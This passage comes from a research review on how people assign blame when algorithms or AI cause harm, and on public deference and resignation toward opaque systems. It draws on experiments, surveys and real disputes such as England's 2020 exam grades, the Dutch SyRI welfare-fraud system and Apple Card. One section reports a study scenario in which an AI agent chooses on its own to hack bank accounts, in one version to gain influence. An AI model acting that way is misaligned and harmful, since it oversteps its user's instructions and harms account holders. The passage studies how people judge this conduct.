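| 225 American and Canadian men | Company's liability for intentional discrimination (0 to 100) | 67 | 49 |

The differences in outrage are small, and the one in the second experiment was not significant until the researchers doubled the sample. They attribute the difference to motive, because people thought the algorithm was less prejudiced than the recruiter.

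The other two groups in that experiment read about the company that had programmed the algorithm. Outrage averaged 5.83 when the company was known for treating women badly, about the same as for a human recruiter. It averaged 4.96 when women had founded the company and it paid men and women equally. Information about the company changed outrage more than replacing a person with a machine did. A company could benefit from talking only about its mysterious algorithm and not about its own conduct.

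Using an algorithm does not always help a company's reputation. In another of the experiments, before people heard about any discrimination, they were more outraged at a company that screened applicants by algorithm than at one that used a person. After they heard about it, they were about equally outraged at both. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports the opposite result on motive. Across four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing.

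These results provide little evidence about the effects of opacity. In the first two experiments in the table, participants were less outraged even though they knew what the algorithm had done wrong. They had read that it penalized any résumé containing the word "women's."

Relying on an algorithm did not protect a public official from blame in experiments with about 4,200 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. In the first two samples, people blamed the judge more if an algorithm had recommended probation than if the judge had decided alone, by about 9 percent of the scale. In the third sample, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. People also blamed the algorithm, but they did not blame the judge any less for it.

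Advice from a probation officer had a similar effect to the algorithm's, so hostility to algorithms alone does not explain the reaction. Many people thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgment. People might react differently to a bank, because they may not expect a loan officer to decide each case personally. The experiments did not vary whether anyone could explain the algorithm's advice.

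### A tool or an agent

In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait made with AI for $432,500. A Paris art collective had selected the image, printed it and put it up for sale. The collective apparently used code adapted from the work of Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist who received none of the money. But Christie's said the picture was "not the product of a human mind," and Reuters called it art "created by artificial intelligence."

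Epstein and colleagues used this case to test whether such language changes who gets credit or blame. About 320 people read about an artwork that either sold at a prestigious auction or broke copyright law and led to a fine. One version described the AI as an artist's tool, and the other as an artist itself.

When the AI was described as an agent, people assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who created the learning algorithm, and less to the artist who used it. Judging by the test statistics, the differences were roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. When people divided the money or the fine among the humans, they also shifted it from the artist to the technologist. The pattern was similar for good and bad outcomes.

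If this applies to lending, describing a model as an independent agent might shift blame from the bank that uses it to the company that built it. Hou and colleagues would not have detected this shift because they grouped developers and deployers together. The agent version in the art experiment both used human-like language and described the AI as acting more independently, so either could have caused the effect, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

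Bigman and colleagues varied the algorithm's actions less. In a study of 737 Americans, they told some participants that a hiring algorithm was like a person with tastes and opinions, and others that it was a mathematical process. People who read the human-like description thought the algorithm was more prejudiced (60 versus 46 out of 100) but were no more outraged (52 in both groups).

It is unclear how often news reports of AI harm describe the AI as an agent. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) notes that larger studies of AI news usually identify broad trends, such as topics and sentiment, and miss finer patterns of language. A count of articles about "AI and governance," for example, does not show whether a report of a wrongful arrest blamed the police, the software company or the software. Coverage of the portrait shows that reports can leave people out, but it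 is only one case and concerned credit for a success.

### AI agents that choose how to act

Newer experiments involve AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had about 160 British and American adults judge an AI system that hacked bank accounts. In one version, the user told it to make money by hacking. In another, the user only told it to make money, and the AI chose to hack. In a third, the AI itself decided to seek money to gain influence. The table shows average ratings from 0 to 100.

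| Who made the choices | Blame for AI | Blame for user | AI could foresee harm | User could foresee harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 47 | 87 | 52 | 81 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 74 | 50 | 69 | 42 |
| AI chose both | 73 | 49 | 69 | 41 |

People partly accepted that a user could not have known what an independent agent would do, but they still gave the user a blame score of about 50, even when the AI had chosen both the goal and the method. The score was 87 in the first version, but much of the difference is explained by the user having ordered a crime in that version.

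When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human carried it out, people consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI. Adding a developer to the story reduced how much people saw the user as a cause, but not how much they saw the AI as one. They also saw the developer as a major cause. An AI that acts independently may therefore protect its user from blame, but not its developer.

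To avoid ambiguity, the researchers told participants what each party had contributed. Participants knew that the AI had chosen to hack, and in the third version they knew why. The experiment is about autonomy, and an autonomous system is not necessarily opaque. A real company might be unable to say whether its agent had misunderstood an instruction or pursued a goal of its own, and people might judge such a case differently.

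### A system that gives no reasons

In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) ran three experiments, with 1,153 people in total, that varied whether an AI system's decision came with an explanation. In the first, a company's system rejected a job applicant named Taylor. In the other two, a hospital's system classified Taylor as non-urgent, and Taylor either received medication after a long wait or died.

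Each participant read one of three versions, in which the system gave no explanation, an acceptable one (such as Taylor's lack of experience), or a discriminatory one (such as Taylor being a woman). Participants then rated how much blame the AI system, its developer and the organization using it deserved.

Across the three experiments, people blamed the system, its developers and its users about as much when the system gave an acceptable explanation as when it gave none. This comparison involved roughly 770 people, enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The result counts against the idea that a lack of explanation protects developers and users from blame, and against the 2022 argument that an explanation makes a machine seem more blameworthy. However, the 2023 paper cites an earlier study in which people blamed users less when a machine explained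 its mistake, so the effect may depend on the situation.

Discriminatory explanations increased blame for developers and, to a lesser extent, for the organizations using the system, but not for the AI itself. Taylor's death increased blame for the hospital the most.

These results suggest a simpler way in which opacity could protect a company. In the first experiment, people blamed the developer less when the system disclosed nothing than when it disclosed that it discriminated. If a company's system discriminates and nobody outside finds out, the company avoids the extra blame. Ordinary secrecy would work as well as technical complexity, because the company does not have to persuade anyone that the system is mysterious.

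However, the experiments did not test the full excuse, which is that even the developer could not explain the system's decision. Participants in the group without an explanation read only that the system gave no reason, so they could have assumed that its developer knew the reason.

In the third experiment, some participants read a sentence saying that the hospital's system had learned which patients to prioritize without explicit rules from its developer. The sentence hardly changed how much control people thought the developer had, and it had no detectable effect on blame. One sentence may not be enough to overcome the assumption that programmers write the rules, which many people in the Searchlight poll seemed to share.

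Participants' general views on blaming machines mattered much more. Some wrote that software cannot be held responsible, and they gave the AI almost no blame. Others accepted that machines can be blamed, and they blamed the AI about as much as they blamed the humans. This second group blamed developers no less than other participants did, and if anything slightly more.

### When the law leaves the machine out

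Participants in those experiments rated each party separately, so they could blame the AI without blaming its developer any less. A jury that divides fault by percentage cannot do this, and under American law it cannot assign any fault to an AI system, which is not a legal person.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested how people reassign blame they first gave to an AI. They trained 199 Americans in the basic legal tests for fault and gave each of them two of four cases, including one in which scammers used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. The mock jurors divided fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI could not be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

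At first, 36 percent of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI. When they had to reassign that fault, some of it went to the victim or the user rather than the deploying company in 27 to 73 percent of cases, depending on how the researchers calculated the shift. All the jurors received the same information, so the experiment cannot show how much their answers would have changed if they had simply repeated the task.

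Even a small shift toward the victim can be expensive. Many American states reduce compensation in proportion to the victim's fault:

compensation = loss × (1 − victim's share of fault)

A victim who loses $100,000 can recover $95,000 if the jury assigns them 5 percent of the fault. Under a stricter rule, contributory negligence, a victim with any share of the fault gets nothing. Learning about such rules rarely changed the mock jurors' findings enough to alter the outcome. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose letting victims collect full compensation from any defendant who deployed or used generative AI carelessly.

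This is a version of the moral crumple zone in which the injured person may take some of the blame. It does not depend on opacity, because the researchers did not vary how well anyone understood the AI. But a black-box description could worsen the problem if it led more jurors to blame the machine.

### Blame for a past harm and support for new rules

People can be less angry about a harm and still want to prevent it from happening again. The Norwegian technology workers were less outraged at the algorithm than at the recruiter, but there was no significant difference in how much they wanted the company to apologize, carry out an internal audit and try to hire more women. With only 155 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

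Lima and colleagues also asked how responsible each party was for making sure the decision was correct. This question is about duties, so it comes closer to measuring demand for oversight than a question about blame does. The table shows the average answers on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Decision | AI system | Developer | Organization using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring (209 people) | 2.66 | 4.10 | 4.03 |
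| Emergency care, second experiment (406 people) | 3.26 | 4.40 | 4.71 |
| Emergency care, third experiment (538 people) | 3.27 | 4.33 | 4.93 |

People consistently gave humans and organizations more of the duty to keep an AI system safe than they gave the AI itself. Neither the harm the system caused nor whether it gave an explanation made much difference. Even people willing to blame the AI seem to expect humans or organizations to keep it safe.

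The lower liability score for algorithms in the experiment by Bigman and colleagues is weaker evidence that machines protect companies than it looks, because it concerned a law that requires proof of intentional discrimination. Someone could reasonably doubt that an algorithm intended anything and still support a rule that makes companies pay for discrimination regardless of intent. The researchers did not ask about such a rule.

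A responsibility gap could be a reason to want new rules. If nobody is clearly to blame for a harm under existing law, legislators can decide in advance who will pay for the next one. Colorado did part of this in 2026. Nguyen and colleagues write that the state's new law covers discrimination claims over important decisions that automated systems materially influenced, and that it divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

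## Whether not understanding AI leads people to defer or give up

New rules for AI need public support, and people who don't understand the technology may not give it. They might defer, leaving decisions to a government, a company or the AI system itself. They might also become resigned, wanting change but feeling powerless to bring it about. The evidence that people respond to AI in either way is indirect. Some studies examine who is willing to use AI and whether people act as though it can predict their behavior. But the main experiments on deferring to government are about energy and the economy, and the surveys of resignation are about personal data.

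### Leaving a complex problem to the government

People who don't understand an important issue might be expected to learn about it. Shepherd and Kay, in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance* (2012), argued that they often avoid it instead, through a chain of five steps:

1. The issue seems too complex to understand.
2. People feel that they can do little about it themselves.
3. They feel dependent on the government to deal with it.
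4. Doubting someone they depend on is uncomfortable, so they trust the government more.
5. They avoid information that might damage this trust, and so remain ignorant.

In each of three experiments, people read either a simple or a complex description of the same topic. The topics were two experimental kinds of fusion power (48 students), a biofuel (46 students) and how the economy works (58 Canadian adults during the 2010 downturn). The table shows the average answers.

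| Subject | What people answered | Simple text | Complex text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | Trust in government agencies to manage it (1 to 9) | 5.39 | 6.31 |
| Biofuel | How dependent the public is on government (1 to 9) | 4.28 | 5.13 |
| Biofuel | Trust in government agencies to manage it (1 to 9) | 4.53 | 5.37 |
| Economy | Number of things they could do to get through the recession (0 to 18) | 7.23 | 5.07 |
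| Economy | How dependent the public is on government (1 to 9) | 3.64 | 4.83 |
| Economy | Trust in government to manage it (1 to 9) | 3.66 | 4.94 |
| Economy | Wish to avoid hearing about it (1 to 7) | 2.40 | 3.12 |

Every difference fits the chain, but the experiments were very small. With so few people, only a difference of more than about half a standard deviation could reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, so any significant result was bound to look large. The order of the steps is also uncertain, because Shepherd and Kay inferred it from statistical models of answers people gave in a single session, which can't establish that trust causes avoidance. Even after people read the complex text, their average wish to avoid economic news was below 4, the midpoint of the scale.

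Two larger studies looked more closely at avoidance. In one, some of the 163 American participants read that the United States had 40 years of oil left, and the others read that it had 240. People who thought energy management was complex were more inclined to "turn a blind eye" to the problem, but this link was clear only among those who had read the 40-year figure.

In the other study, 197 Americans read either a simple or a complex account of the economy and rated their interest in news articles. Among people who said the recession affected them most, the complex account reduced interest in articles with gloomy or vague headlines, but not in those with cheerful ones. Among people less affected, it increased interest in the gloomy articles. If AI's complexity also puts people off, the effect may be strongest among those with the most to lose, such as workers who expect AI to replace them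 soon.

The chain is hard to apply to the black-box description. Someone who can't follow an account of fusion power can still assume that government scientists understand it, but hearing that nobody understands AI leaves a person with no such expert to rely on. Many Americans also start with little faith in the government's ability to regulate AI.

Trusting the government more is also different from wanting less oversight. In the biofuel experiment, readers of the complex text more strongly supported the existing arrangement, in which politicians make the final decisions about energy (4.17 against 3.37). One of the five questions behind that score was how desirable it is for the government to "manage and regulate" Canada's energy. Deference to government could therefore increase support for government regulation while making people less likely to check whether it works. Deference to AI companies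 would more likely reduce support for regulation, but Shepherd and Kay did not study trust in companies.

### Why people who know less about AI are more willing to use it

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found, in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it. Most people expect the opposite. All 36 executives whom researchers asked at a large European insurance company said they would aim AI products at better-informed customers. Tully and colleagues mostly measured knowledge with multiple-choice tests of 17 or 25 questions. The correlations in the table come from their published test statistics, and a negative number means that people who knew less were more willing to use AI.

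| Participants | Measure of willingness | Correlation with knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 27 countries | Share of people with favorable views of AI products | −0.60 |
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments | −0.23 |
| 401 online workers | Use of AI tools over the past six months | −0.28 |
| 1,006 Americans | Preference for AI over a human for five tasks | −0.32 |
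| 1,000 online participants | General readiness to adopt AI | −0.07 |
| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human for 26 tasks | −0.19 |

The comparison of countries is the weakest evidence, despite its large correlation. The researchers measured knowledge with an index of AI jobs, courses and programming activity, and the link shrank by about 40 percent when they accounted for each country's level of development. Among individuals, the link ranges from moderate to almost zero.

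People who knew less about AI preferred it even though they rated it less capable of tasks such as composing a song or flying a plane, and were more afraid that it would turn against humans. In a follow-up survey, they also rated its use as less ethical. Tully and her coauthors argue that AI appeals to these people because it seems magical. Someone who sees a program judge whether a joke is funny may think it has a sense of humor and feel awe, unless they know it works by matching patterns.

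To test this, the researchers asked people how much they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry." People who knew less about AI agreed more. In the sample of 1,006 Americans, seeing AI as magical accounted for roughly 10 to 30 percent of the link between knowledge and willingness to use AI, so most of the link had some other explanation.

In a final experiment with another 1,006 people, some participants judged tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet, while others judged tasks from the same fields that don't, such as checking a news outlet's facts. In the first group, preference for AI was 0.12 points lower on a seven-point scale for each extra correct answer on the knowledge test. In the second group, it was 0.08 points higher. The researchers would expect this reversal if ignorance made AI attractive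 only where its abilities seemed magical.

Careless answering might explain some of the pattern. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on a knowledge test and give answers near the middle of the preference scale. They will seem unusually keen on AI when most people strongly prefer a human, and unusually reluctant to use it when most people are happy to. The larger studies screened out such people with attention checks, which don't catch everyone. Among the undergraduates, 42 percent failed an attention check, but excluding them did not change the conclusion.

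The studies also don't show that teaching people about AI would make them less keen on it, because the researchers only measured what people already knew. Experiments that did provide an explanation suggest the opposite. Chen and colleagues found that a video about how language models produce text made viewers feel more positive about the models, and Cadario and his coauthors found that diagrams made people more willing to let an algorithm check a mole.

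Tully and her coauthors nevertheless suggest that companies selling to people who know little about AI could promote an "aura of magic." The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) warns that this could lead customers to overestimate what AI can do.

It's unclear what this means for regulation, since a person can use a product and still want rules for it. People who know less about AI fear it more, and in the survey by Bullock and colleagues, people who expected serious harm from AI wanted stronger measures. But Lundgren and Tallberg found slightly less support for regulation among people who knew less. Also, AI seems magical to people in these studies because they don't understand it themselves. They may assume that its developers do, so hearing that even the developers don't might increase their wonder or replace it with alarm.

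### Acting as if an AI can predict you

People can also defer to an AI system itself. Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take only Box B or both Box A and Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. The prediction was final before participants chose, but they didn't know what it was.

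| Choice | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Whatever the AI has predicted, taking both boxes pays $1 more. But someone who thinks the AI is good at predicting people might treat their own choice as evidence of what it predicted. If the AI is right with probability p whichever option a person takes, the expected payments on this reasoning are:

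only Box B = 3p

both boxes = p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p

Taking only Box B then looks better if p exceeds two-thirds. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether this reasoning is sound, so giving up the extra dollar is not necessarily irrational.

In the first experiment, with 200 people, 41 percent took only Box B when an AI made the prediction, compared with 26 percent when a random wheel decided what the box held. In the second, with 601 people, the figures were 42 to 45 percent with an AI and 15 percent with a random device. The "AI" made no real predictions, and participants had no information about its accuracy. Naito and Shirado write that over 40 percent of people treated AI as a predictive authority, but some people took only Box B even when nothing was predicting their choice, so the difference due to AI is about 15 to 28 percentage points.

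Belief in the AI's accuracy doesn't fully explain the choices. In the second experiment, people expected the AI to predict their choice correctly about 62 or 63 percent of the time on average, which is better than chance but below the two-thirds needed for giving up the dollar to pay off. People who took only Box B gave similar estimates to people who took both. The researchers think the two groups differed mainly in whether they connected their choice with the prediction.

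The effect also appeared when 303 people were given three everyday scenarios. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer someone a job, based on an AI's prediction of whether that person will interview elsewhere. Across the scenarios, people gave up an available benefit in 27 percent of choices when an AI had made a prediction, 37 percent when a human expert had made one, and 11 percent when there was no prediction.

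In another experiment, 201 people played the box game five times and saw the result of each round. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so anyone who took only Box B got nothing. The share who took only Box B fell over the five rounds but was still 31 percent in the last one.

This is evidence that many people give an AI system authority over their choices without knowing anything about its record, but not that they do so because they don't understand AI. Human experts had an even larger effect, and people who rated their own AI literacy higher were more likely to take only Box B. The literacy result doesn't necessarily contradict Tully and her coauthors, who tested knowledge instead of asking people to rate it. Naito and Shirado also didn't compare an opaque AI with one whose workings people could follow, or ask about regulation. A person might act on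 an AI's supposed prediction in a job search and still want the law to forbid employers from using such predictions.

### Resignation about personal data

People can stop believing that they can influence a technology even if they don't trust it. Draper and Turow, in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (2019), describe people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They call this digital resignation and consider it a rational response to surveillance. They also argue that routine corporate practices encourage it.

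Draper said in an interview on a University of Sydney website that this sense of powerlessness could discourage individual and collective action on privacy, whether or not companies create it deliberately. A company that tells the public nobody understands its AI could have the same effect, even if the statement is true and the company means it as a warning.

In their surveys, Turow and his coauthors count people as resigned if they agree both that they want control over what marketers can learn about them online and that they have come to believe they have little control over it. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don’t Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data*, 58 percent of Americans were resigned in 2015 and 74 percent in the latest survey.

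*Americans Cannot Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) describes that survey, which covered 2,014 adults in August and September 2022 and was funded by an unrestricted grant from Facebook. Because 91 percent of people said they wanted control, the measure depends almost entirely on the second statement, which 79 percent agreed with.

If not understanding technology made people resigned, resignation should be more common among those who know less. The survey included 17 true-or-false statements about how companies and governments handle personal data, and 77 percent of respondents got nine or fewer right. The table shows how low scores overlapped with resignation.

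| Score on the quiz | Resigned (% of all adults) | Not resigned (% of all adults) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or fewer correct | 57 | 20 |
| 10 or more correct | 17 | 5 |

On these figures, about 74 percent of people with low scores were resigned, compared with about 77 percent of people with higher scores, so knowing more seems to make little difference. The earlier survey, reported in *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2015), also counted against ignorance as an explanation. *The Tradeoff Fallacy* rejected marketers' claim that Americans willingly trade their data for discounts, but it found that people who knew more about how marketers use data were more likely to accept a discount in exchange for theirs. Learning how companies collect data may convince some people that resistance is pointless.

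Neither survey rules out a link between resignation and feeling baffled, which is different from scoring badly on a quiz. In the 2022 survey, 60 percent agreed that they did not understand how digital marketers learn about them, but the published results don't show whether these people were more likely to be resigned.

Resigned people seem more likely to give up their data, though many still refuse. When the 2022 survey described a supermarket that offered discounts in return for personal information, 47 percent of people said they would accept, and 81 percent of those who accepted were resigned. The researchers conclude that people give up their data out of resignation rather than because they like the deal. But 74 percent of all respondents were resigned, so a high share among those who accepted is not surprising. The same numbers imply that about 51 percent of resigned people accepted,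 compared with about 34 percent of everyone else.

Research in Germany describes a similar attitude called privacy cynicism. Hoffmann, Lutz and Ranzini studied it with focus groups in *Privacy Cynicism* (2016) and see it as a way for people to justify using online services despite serious worries about privacy. *Data capitalism and the user* (Lutz, Hoffmann and Ranzini, 2020) divides it into uncertainty, powerlessness, mistrust and resignation. Uncertainty comes closest to not understanding a system, and the division allows for people who are uncertain but not resigned. In a summary of the 2020 study, Grant (2021) reports that German internet users did not consider protecting their privacy entirely futile.

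### Feeling powerless and still wanting rules

Someone who has given up on protecting their own data may still want the government to do it. In the 2022 survey, 79 percent of Americans said it was urgent for Congress to regulate how companies use personal information, including 53 percent who said it was very urgent. Turow and his coauthors don't report this separately for resigned people, but the totals set a minimum:

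74% resigned + 79% who call regulation urgent − 100% = 53%

At least 53 percent of Americans, then, were resigned and also thought regulation was urgent. That is at least seven in ten of those who were resigned. Resignation about personal data doesn't stop most people from supporting rules, and it may be one reason they support them, since people who can't solve a problem alone have more need of a law.

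This makes sense because the survey measured personal helplessness, using two statements about what "I" want and can control. The FrameWorks Institute measured collective efficacy for bias in AI, which is about what society or government can do. Confidence in oneself and confidence in government can move in opposite directions. In Shepherd and Kay's economy experiment, people who read the complex text thought of fewer things they could do for themselves but were more confident that the government could manage the economy.

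Personal helplessness could still matter a great deal for political action. A simple model is that people act when

chance that their effort changes the outcome × value of the change > cost of the effort

Someone who thinks they have almost no influence can still tell a pollster that regulation is urgent, but may not take the time to write to a legislator or join a campaign. If the black-box description makes people feel helpless, support for regulation could stay high in polls while fewer people do anything to bring it about. This remains a hypothesis, because neither the Annenberg privacy surveys nor the experiments described here measured political action.

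If people lost their sense of collective efficacy, the belief that they can achieve something by acting together, their support for oversight itself would be more likely to fall, because people have little reason to want a law that they expect to achieve nothing. Even then, support may not disappear, since many Americans want the government to regulate AI even though they doubt it can do the job well.

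### Does AI seem inevitable?

Believing that AI is inevitable is closer to fatalism than feeling personally helpless is, but the belief can mean several things. A person might think that AI will keep improving whatever anyone does, that it will take most jobs, or that no law could affect how companies use it. Only the last gives a reason to reject regulation. Governments set standards for electrical wiring, for example, even though the spread of electricity may have looked unstoppable.

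Commentators sometimes infer this belief from polls that measure something else. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* describes Americans as anxious about AI "even as they see its expansion as all but inevitable." The Fox News poll the article discusses found that six in ten voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. Voters could think this whether or not they believe AI can be slowed down, and some may be hoping that someone will do so.

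A sense of inevitability might also make people approve of AI rather than just put up with it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Do People Defend Unjust, Inept, and Corrupt Systems?* summarizes a research review by Kay and Justin Friesen on why people defend existing institutions. People are more likely to defend a system when it is under threat, when they depend on it, when they can't escape it or when they feel little control over their own lives. Kay distinguishes this from acquiescence because people come to see the way things are as the way they should be.

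If people respond to AI in the same way, they would demand less oversight than people who are merely resigned, because resigned people still want something to change. But the review covers laboratory and cross-national studies of social systems, and people may not yet see AI as an established part of society that they feel a need to defend.

Opinion on data centers, which house the computers behind AI, suggests that Americans have not generally come to accept AI's expansion. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026, 49 percent opposed building new data centers in their area (31 percent strongly), while 21 percent were in favor. But local officials can approve or reject a proposed data center, and people can object to one without knowing how AI works or believing that anyone can stop its development. Some opponents may expect the company to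 build somewhere else.

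## Public disputes over systems said to be black boxes

People in real disputes have more at stake than survey respondents, because a bad grade, a fraud investigation or a low credit limit gives them a reason to find out how a system works and to challenge it. Records of these disputes show who called a system mysterious, when, and what happened next. They can't show that the description caused the outcome, because nobody can observe the same dispute without that description.

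Famous disputes are also an unrepresentative sample, because a dispute becomes famous only if somebody complains. If hearing that nobody understands a system persuades people not to complain, they leave no lawsuit or news story to study. Researchers can therefore learn little from these cases about whether calling a system a black box makes people feel that challenging it is pointless.

### England's exam grades

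The British government canceled two sets of exams in 2020 because of the pandemic: A-levels, which largely decide who gets into which university, and GCSEs, which most students take at 16. Schools in England instead estimated each student's grade, and exam boards then standardized the estimates, as Whittaker explains in *Boris Johnson claims exams fiasco has been ‘sorted out’*.

Ofqual, the exams regulator, designed the method and published it in a technical report on August 13, the day students received their A-level results. For each school and subject, a formula set the share of students who should get each grade:

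P = C + r(q − p)

Here C is the share of the school's students who got that grade in recent years, and r is the fraction of students whose earlier exam results are available. National data are also used to predict a share from those earlier results. The predicted share is q for this year's group and p for previous groups. Suppose 20 percent of a school's biology students usually got an A, and earlier results predict 24 percent for this year's group and 22 percent for previous groups. If everyone's earlier results are available, 22 percent of this year's students get an A.

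Teachers had also ranked their students, and the exam boards assigned grades in that order. In large classes, the teachers' proposed grades had no effect. Nearly 40 percent of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' estimates, and a strong student could lose a top grade because earlier students at the same school had rarely earned one.

Students protested, some outside the Department for Education in London. On August 17 ministers gave in and let the schools' own grades stand. Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, resigned the following week, and The London Economic reported that the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, denied forcing her out. PublicTechnology's *Johnson blames 'mutant algorithm' for exams debacle* (2020) reported that on August 26 Johnson told students in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. The Canary reported that Jonathan Slater,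 the education department's most senior official, would also leave his post, because Johnson saw "a need for fresh official leadership."

Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm" only after the protests had succeeded, so the phrase can't have caused the reversal. It was also a poor description, because "mutant" suggests a program that changed in a way nobody intended. The formula did what Ofqual designed it to do, which was to keep each school's results close to those of earlier years. Ministers had asked for a national pattern of grades similar to previous years. By then the formula was not secret, and it was far simpler than a neural network. Some people may have found the method opaque because they lacked the expertise to follow a long technical report, but students understood enough to object that other people's results were holding them back.

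Critics rejected Boris Johnson's attempt to blame the algorithm. In FE News' *Boris Johnson and the ‘mutant algorithm’*, the union leader Kevin Courtney called it "brazen" to shrug off "a disaster that his own Government created." The opposition Labour party accused Johnson of trying to avoid responsibility. According to *The school grading drama unfolds in five acts*, an essay from the higher education think tank HEPI, the education department and Ofqual took most of the blame.

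These are the views of opponents and commentators, so they don't show how the wider public divided the blame. Two officials lost their posts, while Williamson was still education secretary the following January. His staying in office doesn't show that people believed the algorithm was at fault, because a prime minister can keep a minister for other reasons.

The government then abandoned the formula instead of correcting it. In January 2021 Williamson told Ofqual that teachers would assess their own students that year, which HEPI describes as shifting responsibility onto teachers.

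### The Dutch welfare-fraud system

The Dutch government kept its SyRI system (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication") secret. SyRI linked records from tax authorities, benefit agencies and local councils to find people who might be committing fraud. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data. When it flagged someone, officials could keep the resulting "risk report" for up to two years and had no duty to tell the person.

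The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) traces SyRI back to a 2005 project in which officials in 65 municipalities compared water use with what people on social assistance said about their living arrangements. After the data protection authority criticized this, investigators set up a separate environment, called the "black box", for linking records and developing risk profiles. It closed in 2010. The name apparently referred to a closed workspace, not to technology that nobody could understand.

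In March 2018 a coalition of civil rights groups and two individuals sued the government, and a trade union federation later joined them. They described SyRI as a secret tracking system that used deep learning. The government replied that it only compared existing records with the help of "a simple decision tree." In court, it outlined how the model scored each case:

score = points for first indicator + points for second indicator + …

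Indicators that were less likely to occur earned more points. A case became a potential hit only if its score reached a preset cut-off. The government would not disclose the indicators, because people might change their behavior to avoid detection.

Opponents of SyRI could make it sound more intrusive by saying it used deep learning, and the government had a reason to call it a decision tree, which sounded harmless. The judges could not tell who was right, because the government had made what they called "a deliberate choice" to withhold the risk model. They assumed that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time, but noted that the law allowed it to. Despite this uncertainty, a headline in The Next Web (2020), *Court orders moratorium on black box AI that detects welfare fraud*, presented SyRI as the kind of AI that the government said it was not.

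On February 5, 2020, the court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights and therefore had no binding effect. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to link records, but they objected that outsiders could not check whether SyRI did this fairly. People would struggle to defend themselves against a risk report without knowing what had produced it.

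The government had used SyRI only in neighborhoods it considered problem areas. The judges saw a risk of bias against poorer people and immigrants, but they did not find that SyRI had discriminated. The secrecy made it impossible to assess whether the safeguards against bias were adequate. The judges also objected to the amount of data involved and the lack of an independent review before each project.

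The ruling left room for some secrecy. The judges said the law had to provide either insight into the risk model or other safeguards to make up for its absence. An independent inspector with full access might have been one such safeguard. The same reasoning would apply to both a decision tree and a neural network, because it depends on what outsiders can verify rather than on how complicated the model is.

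Opacity therefore led to a stricter limit on the government through judges applying a human rights treaty, not through a change in public opinion. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) reports that the United Nations expert Philip Alston called the judgment a "clear victory" for people worried about digital welfare systems. Alston had warned the court about the threat to the rights of the poorest, a concern people could share without believing that SyRI was beyond human understanding.

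### Apple Card

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched an Apple-branded credit card in August 2019. Goldman Sachs decided who got credit and how much. On November 7 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times as high as his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He said a customer service agent could not explain the difference, and suggested that the bank was using a "black box" algorithm.

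A co-founder of Apple then tweeted that he had also received much better terms than his wife. Within days, the bank reviewed both cases and raised the two women's limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped a rule that made new customers wait six months before they could appeal.

The New York State Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, published the findings of its investigation in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). It analyzed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants using regression, a statistical method that can compare men and women whose finances are alike. It found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results, and it found no evidence that the bank had intentionally treated women differently.

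When the regulator asked about the people who had complained, the bank could identify the factors behind every decision, such as credit score, income, debt and missed payments. Many of the couples assumed that sharing their finances entitled them both to the same terms, but the spouses usually had different credit records, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

The algorithm was therefore a black box to the customers, and apparently to the agent who took the call, but much less so to the bank. American law requires lenders to explain why they refuse credit, but not how they set a limit. The regulator thought the bank had been unprepared for results that surprised people, partly because it was under pressure to launch the card by a particular date. It concluded that a more open process could have prevented some of the confusion.

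The customers wanted to know why two limits differed, and a list of factors can often answer that, even though it doesn't fully explain how a model turns those factors into a dollar amount. These customers lacked reasons for the decisions, and in Grimmelikhuijsen's experiments, reasons increased trust more than access to the algorithm did. The investigation relied on data that the bank supplied.

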